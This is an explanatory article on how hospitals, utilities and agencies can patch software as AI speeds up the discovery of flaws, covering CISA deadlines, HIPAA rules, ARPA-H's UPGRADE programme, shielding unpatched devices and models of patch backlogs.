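|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
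| Yes | No | Full | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Full | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Full | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

A flaw in the catalogue must now be fixed within 14 days, or within three if at least two of the other answers indicate high risk. A flaw like the one WannaCry used lets an attack spread by itself and gives the attacker full control, so it must be fixed within three days even on a machine that isn't exposed to the internet.

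The bigger change may be that agencies can wait to fix less urgent flaws. CISA examined the flaws at one large agency and found that only 1% had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a CISA official, expects this flexibility to free up time for the urgent patches.

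Suppose an agency has 1,000 open vulnerabilities and closes 100 a month, or 10%. If 600 of them can wait, the same 100 closures are 25% of the remaining 400. At that rate, half of a batch would be fixed in about two and a half months instead of six and a half. The real saving is likely to be smaller because one Windows update usually fixes many flaws, so staff save little by deferring a minor flaw if the same update contains an urgent fix. They save most on machines they no longer have to update that month.

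Agencies also need the answers to the four questions. CISA says it publishes three of the answers for every CVE, so the agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. But VulnCheck, which sells this kind of information, counts ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs. Agencies would have to judge the rest by hand, using some of the same people who do the patching.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. A deadline also can't help when the patch doesn't work, as with the Zyxel switches.

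None of this binds a city, a private hospital or a water company. Large electricity companies have their own patching rule, CIP-007, but small water utilities have none. CISA encourages everyone to adopt the new priorities, and a county could use the table even if it isn't ready to commit to patching within three days.

### The hospital deadline that keeps moving

American hospitals nearly got a patching deadline of their own. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the first changes since 2013 to the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The changes would require hospitals, clinics, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them to patch critical vulnerabilities within 15 calendar days, according to the law firm Foley (2025).

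Under the proposal's text, as quoted in ManageEngine's *HIPAA Security Rule updates*, the 15 days would start when the hospital identified the need for a patch or, if no patch existed, when one became available. Hospitals would also have to keep a list of their equipment and a map of their networks, and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. Many hospitals would find the equipment list more useful than the deadline, because staff cannot patch machines they have forgotten about.

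The proposed update to the HIPAA Security Rule has stalled. In September 2025 the government expected to take final action in May 2026. It now lists the rule as a "long-term action" with a date of July 2027, according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026). HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) allows 240 days to comply after a final rule is published, so most hospitals would have until about March 2028 even if the government keeps to July 2027. Until then the existing rule applies, and it sets no deadline for applying security fixes.

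One objection is cost, which HHS estimated at about $9.3 billion in the first year for all the changes together, according to the National Law Review. The EHR Association, which represents makers of patient records software, also objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that parts of the proposal require companies to follow "authoritative sources" without naming any.

A September bill from Democratic senators would make security standards binding and give hospitals $1.3 billion to meet them (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards*). That is about 14% of the HHS estimate, though the estimate also covers clinics, insurers and suppliers, and the bill's standards may cost a different amount.

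A 15-day limit would have protected the English trusts that obeyed it from WannaCry with more than six weeks to spare, because the patch was 59 days old when the attack began. The same limit could have left an OpenEMR clinic exposed. The first recorded attack came 14 days after version 8.5.0 was released, so a clinic that upgraded on the last permitted day would have been a day late.

The limit would have done little to speed up fixes for scanners containing DCMTK if a patch counts as "available" only once the scanner's maker releases an update. A deadline for hospitals to install patches needs to be paired with one for manufacturers to release them.

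### UPGRADE: rehearsing a patch on a copy of the hospital

Deadlines do not give hospitals more technicians to install patches. The US health research agency ARPA-H, which helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, is trying to reduce the work of patching. In May 2024 it launched the Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE) programme and said it would invest more than $50 million. ARPA-H's director at the time, Renee Wegrzyn, wanted to cut the time between detecting a flaw in a device and safely installing a patch to "a matter of days", MeriTalk reported.

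The plan is to test each fix on a simulated hospital before changing anything on a ward. The simulation would contain digital twins, which are software models that behave like the hospital's infusion pumps, scanners and other devices. Other tools would search the devices' software for flaws and write a defence against each one. The hospital could then use the simulation to check whether a defence works and what else it disrupts.

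ARPA-H divides the work into four technical areas. The last two columns of the table are inferences from its description.

| Technical area | Stages it could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for managing vulnerabilities | Customer testing, scheduling, installation, verification | Getting permission to change the device |
| Digital twins of equipment | Customer testing, part of the maker's validation | Tests that need the real device |
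| Automatic detection of flaws | Discovery | Confirming that a flaw matters on that device |
| Automatic development of defences | Code change | The maker's build, approval and signature |

UPGRADE therefore covers more of the process than most AI patching projects, which end once they have a code change. It also addresses the disagreement between IT staff and clinicians, seen in both England and Australia, over when a system could stop. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes one of the funded teams, ARMOR-H, which plans a dashboard that estimates how patching a device would affect patient care. A ward manager might agree to an update sooner if the dashboard showed that it would delay two scans on a Tuesday evening than if they had heard only that there might be some disruption.

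The digital twins will be hard to get right. A twin of an infusion pump might answer network requests exactly as the pump does but miss a delay in the motor. For a new flaw, the team also needs the twin to fail the same way as the real device, which generally means running the maker's own software in it. That takes the maker's help or a lot of reverse engineering. A hospital may have hundreds of device models in several software versions, and somebody has to update each twin whenever the real device changes.

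The other difficulty is permission, because even a tested patch cannot be installed on a scanner that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer. ARPA-H expects equipment manufacturers to take part, which would solve this for their own products. For other devices, the automatic defence may have to change the surrounding network instead.

No UPGRADE team seems to have published results from a working hospital by late 2026. This is not surprising, since Vanderbilt announced its funding only in February, some 20 months after the program's launch. The most useful results will be the number of devices patched, the time each patch took and how often the simulation missed a fault. A count of flaws found would add little, since other AI tools already find more than hospitals can deal with.

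### Letting the supplier run the software

A small clinic can avoid most patching by using hosted software. The supplier runs the program on its own servers, and the clinic's staff use it through a web browser. When the supplier installs a fix, it protects all its customers at once. The clinic no longer has to test the update, find a quiet evening to install it or check that it worked.

People often cite the July 2025 attacks on Microsoft SharePoint as an argument for hosting. SharePoint is a program for sharing documents and running internal websites. Customers can install it on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft hosts. Attackers broke into many of the customers' own servers, including some at US government agencies, before Microsoft had a working fix. Microsoft said SharePoint Online was not affected.

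Microsoft had released patches on 8 July for closely related flaws, but the attackers found a way around them. Customers who ran their own SharePoint servers then had to install better patches, which Microsoft started releasing on 20 July. They also had to replace their servers' secret keys and look for signs of a break-in, because the attackers had stolen keys from some servers and could use them to get back in after the patch. A city with one SharePoint administrator might have spent days on this, while a city using SharePoint Online had nothing to install.

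The attacks show that hosting spared customers the work of patching in this case, but they are weak evidence about how quickly hosted services get fixes in general. The flaws may never have worked in Microsoft's hosted version, because a hosted service can run different code from the version that customers install.

Governments can also set deadlines for hosting providers. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, will make its new vulnerability rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match CISA's directive (FedRAMP, 2026). A county that buys an approved service may benefit from those rules without hiring anyone. Some suppliers run a separate version for federal customers, so the county would need to check that it is buying the approved one.

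Hosting suits records, email, payroll and tax systems. It can't replace the software inside a scanner, a relay or a pump controller, which has to run where the equipment is. Staff still have to patch their own PCs and protect their passwords, because someone who steals a doctor's password can usually log in to a hosted system as that doctor.

The customer also gives up control over when updates are installed. A clinic that runs its own copy of OpenEMR can skip a release that breaks its group therapy pages. If a supplier hosts the system and installs that release for everyone, the clinic has to work around the fault until the supplier fixes it. The CrowdStrike crash happened partly because customers could not delay one kind of update.

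### When everyone shares one supplier

When a shared supplier fails, it can disrupt many hospitals at once. Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company, passes insurance claims and payments between insurers and a large share of US hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024 attackers encrypted its systems with ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected those systems. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and clinics could not send bills for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

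The attack on Change Healthcare could have cost a hospital its income that month even if the hospital had patched every machine it owned. A patch would not have helped Change Healthcare either. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access page that lacked multi-factor authentication. Customers had little chance of noticing this weakness because they could not inspect the supplier's systems.

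An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run their own server, and each has a 5% chance of a break-in every year. About 50 clinics a year would lose their records system. If they all move to one supplier with a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the average falls to five clinics a year. But all 1,000 clinics would lose their systems together about once every 200 years, with no losses in the other years.

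In this example, hosting is better unless a clinic suffers more than ten times as much when all the others fail at the same time. The difference would often be smaller than that, but 1,000 clinics failing together is still worse for each of them, because patients can't go to a neighbouring clinic and the technicians who restore systems have many customers waiting. The supplier is also a more attractive target than any one clinic, so its chance of a break-in may be higher than its better security would suggest.

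I still expect hosting to be safer for a practice that upgrades once a year, as long as the practice can keep working when the supplier is down. It can keep recent copies of its appointment list and patients' medication lists on a separate computer. A hospital can arrange in advance to send claims through a second company and test that route every few months. Suppliers can limit the damage by keeping customers' systems separate and releasing updates in stages.

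### Preparing for a "patch wave"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects all of these arrangements to come under more strain. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws in many products at once. He blames "technical debt", the repairs that software makers have put off for years. Computer Weekly quotes his prediction of a "forced correction" across open-source, commercial and hosted software.

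The NCSC's main advice to organisations is to first patch the devices at the edge of their networks, which attackers can reach from the internet, and then work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. CISA's table leads to much the same order, since exposed machines generally get the shortest deadlines.

The NCSC also recommends automatic "hot" patching, which changes a program while it is running, so nobody has to restart the machine. This would remove one of the main reasons hospitals in the Australian study gave for refusing dates. But it works only where the software supports it, and hospitals would still need to roll out updates in stages.

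Whitehouse warns that unsupported systems "can't receive updates", in a passage quoted in Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming*. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends that organisations make sure they can detect and contain an attack, whichever flaw let it in.

### Shielding a machine that has no fix

The simplest way to shield a vulnerable device is to isolate it from most of the network. Suppose a hospital has an image-viewing station that still contains the DCMTK flaws. A network engineer lists the few machines the station needs to reach, perhaps the image archive and the maker's support service, and sets a firewall to block all other connections. An attacker who takes over a receptionist's PC can then no longer connect to the station and use up its memory.

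The station is still vulnerable to attacks from the machines it has to trust. One of the DCMTK flaws lets a malicious image server write files onto a computer that fetches images from it. If an attacker takes over the hospital's archive, the firewall will let that attack through.

Filters can block some attacks that arrive over a permitted connection by checking each message and dropping those that match a known attack. For example, exploiting the worst libIEC61850 flaw requires a connection request with a maximum message size below 20 bytes. Ordinary control software does not need messages that small, so a filter could reject these requests without affecting normal work. For the DCMTK worklist flaw, a filter could reject any list name that contains the symbols for "go up one folder".

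Defenders can write such a rule as soon as the upstream fix is public, because the fix shows what a harmful message looks like. AI could draft and test one in hours, long before the device's maker builds an update. This may be the quickest way for a hospital or utility to benefit from AI's speed, because the rule requires no change to the device and no signature from the maker.

But a filter works only if it can parse the device's protocol, and many products do not support the protocols used in hospitals and substations. Filters also cannot read encrypted messages without the keys. They may slow messages down, which could be dangerous for the GOOSE messages that make a circuit breaker open.

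A filter also cannot easily recognise a harmful command that looks normal. The attackers who changed settings at American water utilities used the manufacturers' own programming software, and a command to stop a pump looks the same whoever sends it. Isolation would have worked better for those utilities.

According to the table of CISA's new deadlines, taking a machine off the internet gives staff longer to fix every flaw that is not in the KEV catalogue. Tenable reports in *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* that 76.7% of CVEs would get more time. That is lower than the table implies, so Tenable may be counting only the flaws that could then wait for the next upgrade. Either way, an afternoon's work on a firewall could make dozens of patches less urgent.

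### What shields need and how they fail

A shield needs less testing than a patch but more maintenance. Someone has to know what each device connects to, write the rules, change them when the hospital buys a new archive, and read the alerts. A large hospital may have a network team for this, but a water utility with two employees will probably need a contractor to set up a gateway and come back when something changes.

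Isolation most often fails because the network has connections its owner doesn't know about. A supplier adds a modem for its technicians to log in, or an engineer opens a connection for a weekend's work and forgets to close it. The Booba ransomware reached a local government's computers through a link to its water plant. Staff may also bring an attack past the firewall on a laptop or USB stick.

The shield can also have flaws of its own, so staff have to patch firewalls and gateways quickly.

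No studies seem to compare shielded and unshielded institutions the way Edwards compared federal agencies with everyone else. The evidence comes mainly from attacks that a shield would have stopped, such as WannaCry. Investigators hear less about shields that failed quietly or that blocked a doctor from opening an image when the doctor needed it.

A hospital can test whether a scanner is isolated from the rest of its network. A technician can plug a laptop into the network in another department and try to connect to the scanner. If the scanner responds, the isolation isn't working, even if the network diagram shows the scanner as isolated. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after every change to the network.

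## How much time AI-written fixes could save

Speeding up one step of a process saves, at most, the time that step used to take. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to computers that share a calculation among several processors. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by this factor:

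speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a fix takes 100 days to reach a machine and programmers spend 10 of those days writing it, so *p* is 0.1. If AI lets them write it ten times as fast, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1, and the fix arrives after 91 days. Even if AI wrote it instantly, the other steps would still take 90 days.

### The substation

The maintainer of libIEC61850 fixed four flaws within a day, and a release followed 76 days later. Equipment makers then have to build and test their own updates. Nobody has published how long this takes, so the table assumes 90 days. Utilities covered by CIP-007 then have up to 70 days to assess and install a patch, or longer if they write a mitigation plan. With the full 70 days, the total is 237 days.

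| Change | Days saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Write the fix instantly | 1 | 0.4% |
| Halve the wait for a release | 38 | 16% |
| Halve the equipment maker's work | 45 | 19% |
| Halve the utility's time | 35 | 15% |
| Halve all three later stages | 118 | 50% |

The assumed 90 days hardly affects the first row. If the maker needed 30 days, an instant fix would still save only 0.6% of the total.

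Publishing the fix a day sooner might not even have reduced the danger by a day. Agarwal had kept the flaws private, so attackers got their best chance to learn about them when the maintainer published the fix, and that chance would also have come a day sooner.

However, the maintainer could respond within a day partly because AI had already helped. Agarwal argues that AI shortened everything up to the fix, including the maintainer's work of checking the report. If checking and fixing the flaws had taken the 90 days that finders customarily allow, the whole process would have lasted 326 days, and cutting those 90 days to one would have saved 27%. Even faster coding could then save at most one more day.

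Many software makers met the 90-day limit before AI could help them much. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, claimed that 96.9% of those it found were fixed in time, as cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). Anthropic's Glasswing figures show that volunteers can be much slower, so AI could save more time on the software they maintain.

### Two OpenEMR clinics

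About four weeks passed between AISLE's first reports to OpenEMR and version 8.0.0, which contained most of the fixes. If AI had made writing and releasing the fixes instant, clinics could have had them 28 days earlier.

A clinic that installs every release within a week would have had the fixes 7 days after the report instead of 35, an 80% reduction. A clinic that upgrades once a year, on an arbitrary date, waits about six months on average after a release. Its total wait from report to installation would have fallen from 210 days to 182, a 13% reduction. Upgrading twice a year would have saved this clinic about 91 days without AI.

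Faster fixes therefore help most where staff already install them quickly. The slower clinic would gain more from a cheaper, safer upgrade.

### Products that never get a fix

When a maker has stopped supporting a product, its owner may never get a fix. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, let attackers steal sensitive information from servers that used the OpenSSL encryption library. The fix was simple, and many web server owners installed it quickly, but Murphy and Stone note that owners of industrial control systems and firewalls had to wait weeks for the makers to rebuild and test their firmware. Owners never received the update if the maker had gone out of business.

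Suppose a hospital expects to keep such a device for another five years. If a repair company used AI to produce an update in 30 days, and testing and installation took another 150, the device would be exposed for 180 days instead of 1,825, about 90% less.

This is by far the largest saving in these examples, but achieving it takes more than writing code, as with unsupported scanners. A correct version of OpenSSL had been available since the flaw became public.

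### When updates arrive faster than staff can install them

Amdahl's law describes the progress of one fix, but every fix competes with others for the same staff. A simple model treats the backlog as a queue:

change in backlog each month = updates arriving − updates installed

Suppose a hospital's staff can test and install 110 updates a month and suppliers release 100. The hospital has a backlog of 200, which shrinks by 10 a month. Then suppliers start using AI and release 200 updates a month. The backlog grows by 90 a month and reaches 1,280 after a year. If staff install updates in the order they arrive, a new update then waits almost 12 months, compared with less than two months before the change.

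Cisco's Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). But even if arrivals in the example went back to 100 after a year, the hospital would need another nine years to cut its backlog to 200, because it has so little spare capacity.

The actual number of flaws has risen about as fast as in this example. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Microsoft published 5,552 between January and November, compared with 1,178 in the same months of 2025, according to *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count of Microsoft's own data by the IT firm KBY Technologies. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many (Krebs, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

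The security company Detectify examined 1,293 firms and found that between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Counting only open flaws exaggerates the typical delay because it misses most of the flaws that staff fixed within a few days.

The model also assumes that staff never install more than 110 updates a month, however long the queue. Verizon's figures suggest that organisations fix more when the load rises, but not enough to keep up.

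### Hundreds of fixes in one update

The number of flaws can rise much faster than the amount of work. KBY Technologies points out that one cumulative Windows update installs every Windows fix, whether there are 200 or 1,400. If suppliers in the example fixed twice as many flaws but released only 10% more updates, 110 updates would arrive each month, and the backlog would stay the same size.

Cumulative updates also make it easier to catch up. A hospital that has missed six months of Windows updates can generally install the latest one and get the earlier fixes with it, so it would not need nine years to install the fixes one by one.

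This helps most with office PCs. But staff have to update products such as SharePoint Server and SQL Server separately, and decide which to update first. Each had more than 150 flaws in KBY Technologies' count for 2026. A hospital also has dozens of suppliers whose products don't share an update, and some suppliers release new versions more often as they fix more flaws. OpenEMR, for example, released four versions in 110 days.

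If one fix in an update of several hundred breaks a clinical program, the hospital usually can't remove that fix alone. It has to go without the whole update until the supplier corrects the fault, or find a way to keep the program working with the update installed.

### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that become public. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of newly exploited flaws with the number published in the same period. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

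The number of flaws exploited has mostly grown much more slowly than the number published, although Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a sharp rise in exploited flaws in 2025.

| Count | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Talos, year on year, in Hinton | Up 105% | Additions to CISA's KEV catalogue up 37% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous half-year, in Garrity | Up 45% | Up 10% |
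| Microsoft flaws, January to November 2026 against 2025, in KBY Technologies | Up 371% | 21, down from 23 |
| Google, January to August 2026, in Greig | Monthly number doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| New flaws rated 7 or more out of ten, 2025 against 2024, in Rapid7 | Not given | 146, up from 71 |

If 2% of the 200 monthly updates in the example fix a flaw that attackers will use, only four are urgent. The hospital could install those four first and let the others wait. CISA's new deadlines for federal agencies follow the same reasoning.

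It is hard to know which four. Staff have to choose before the attacks begin, and half of the flaws that researchers find with AI let an attacker run code remotely, according to Google's figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Attackers value such flaws, though Garrity's comparison suggests that they have not yet used AI-found flaws more often than others. It may be too early to tell, because most of Microsoft's 2026 flaws became public after June and attackers often take months to start using a flaw.

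Organisations are slow to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, which used Bitsight's data from February 2026. Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws and 107 days to patch the others, so putting the exploited ones first saved only about 20 days. If a long queue were the only problem, those flaws should have been patched much sooner. Slow suppliers, scarce maintenance windows and forgotten machines can delay an urgent fix even when staff have nothing else to install.

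### How fast attackers now move

Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. On average, attacks started three days after a flaw became public, and 71% of exploitation began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or tricking anyone into clicking.

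Other companies' figures are similar. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. Attackers can be even faster when attack code is public. CrowdStrike found that they used 91% of such flaws within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes (Cerrudo, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, 2026).

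All these percentages cover only flaws that attackers have used. Attackers never use the great majority of flaws, so the chance that a new flaw will come under attack within a week is much lower than 71%.

Garrity's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation is much longer, at 80 days. It covers 495 flaws, including many that had been public for months or years before anyone was known to use them, whereas Rapid7's set concentrates on serious new flaws. Garrity's median was still down from 120 days in 2025, so attackers seem to be getting faster on this measure too.

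An organisation that takes 87 days to patch exploited flaws will usually be late by any of these counts. If AI-written fixes saved it 30 days, it would still take 57 days, well beyond the first week. Only a much larger change would put it ahead of the attackers, but the 30 days would still help because attackers keep looking for unpatched machines long after the first attack.

Sometimes the only quick defence is to switch the software off. In November 2026 a researcher published more than 30 serious flaws, with attack code, in N-central, a program that IT teams use to manage networks remotely. Its maker, N-able, took offline the copies it hosted and told other customers to turn off their servers, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*. A hospital can't easily switch off its patient records system for a few days, the way an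 IT contractor can with a tool like N-central.

### How a fix can reveal the flaw

Attackers can compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw, as they could with DCMTK. If the new version checks the length of a message, for example, the old version probably mishandled messages that were too long. An attacker then tries such messages on the old version until one does something useful.

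Ivanti's customers had this problem in 2025. According to Agarwal's account, the release that attackers probably studied came out in February and looked like routine maintenance, so customers had no reason to hurry to install it. By mid-March, weeks before the advisory, the attackers were breaking into equipment that didn't have the release installed.

AI makes this comparison easier. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who asked GPT-4 to analyse the fixes for a flaw in a remote-login library and used the answer to build a working attack. One of the paper's two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions and the code's change history. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones should be much better at this. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, suggested in September that attackers may find it more efficient to use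 AI this way than to look for unknown flaws.

Publishing fixes sooner can therefore leave a slow institution worse off. If attackers learn about a flaw only from its fix, the exposure is:

days exposed = installation date − (publication date + days attackers need)

Suppose a clinic upgrades its software only on 1 December, and attackers need a week to turn a published fix into an attack. If the software project publishes the fix on 1 October, the clinic is exposed for 54 days, from 8 October. If AI helps the project publish on 1 September, the clinic is exposed for 84 days. A clinic that installs every update within three days is protected in both cases.

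Early publication would harm the clinic less if attackers could have found the flaw without the fix. This is becoming more likely because attackers can run AI models on the same code. If they can find the flaw themselves, holding back the fix would leave everyone exposed, including clinics that patch promptly. A maintainer with an early fix could use the time to prepare a tested release, warn the makers of products that contain the code, and publish everything together.

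### Whether AI favours attackers when defenders patch slowly

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. They argue that many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, and that AI will end this protection. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, which suggests how many might be at risk.

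The argument depends first on AI making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled work and has a 2% chance of earning a $100,000 ransom. The expected ransom is $2,000, less than the attack costs, so the criminal looks elsewhere. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worth trying, even though the clinic's security is no worse. Moody's also expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets as attack costs fall.

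There is still little evidence that this has happened. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter described attacks in which AI played a working part, and people still chose the targets. The true share may be higher, because victims can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* concludes that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents. Moody's expects the remaining obstacles, such as computing costs and restricted access to the best models, to be temporary.

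The claim that attackers will exploit published flaws sooner has more support. It is consistent with both the fall in Garrity's median and the experiments with fixes. But in the first half of 2026, attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, a similar number to earlier periods, even though far more flaws were available. This suggests that some attackers are faster but are not yet taking advantage of the larger number of flaws.

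Murphy and Stone also argue that faster fixes will do little for these organisations, because writing fixes is not what delays them. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 its staff spent a few days installing a fix for Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, but missed an old application they had forgotten, so a faster fix would not have protected it. Attackers began exploiting that application on 13 May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down on 30 July.

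One proposed answer is "differential access", in which AI developers offer their most capable models to selected defenders first while restricting them for everyone else, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Garrity, who is otherwise sceptical of Glasswing, thinks such access favours defenders for now because software makers can find flaws before attackers do.

How much this helps a hospital or utility depends on how long the advantage lasts. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability, according to Poireault. Four months is long enough for Microsoft to find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to most office PCs in a monthly update. The substation in the earlier example needs 237 days, or almost eight months. Attackers could have a similar model before the utility installs the fix, even if the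 maintainer found the flaw on the first day.

Supporters of differential access recognise that many defenders lack the staff to use advanced tools, and suggest reaching them through outside service providers. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, wants governments to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair, according to an abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). Either approach could help a two-person water utility more than a licence for an AI model would.

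The strongest reply to Murphy and Stone is that AI can also speed up the steps after a fix is written. The Equifax case supports both this view and theirs. As they acknowledge, an AI system that monitored the company's network traffic might have found the forgotten server. AI could also identify flaws that don't affect an organization, for example because staff have turned off the vulnerable feature, so that staff have more time for the others.

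Murphy and Stone doubt that slow organisations will get these benefits soon. Programming tools spread easily because most software uses a fairly small number of languages. But every hospital's network is different, so a tool that lists its equipment or tests its updates needs local setup, and somebody has to pay for the tool and maintain it. They recommend starting with cheaper measures, such as recording how long each patch takes to reach every machine and giving one senior person the authority to remove obstacles.

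Amdahl's law limits these later improvements too. Suppose 30 of the utility's 70 days are a wait for a planned outage, and AI makes all the other work after the fix ten times as fast. The total falls from 237 days to about 52, a saving of 78%. The wait for the outage, an eighth of the original total, is now more than half of what remains. To save much more time, the utility would need more frequent planned outages or a second relay on the line.
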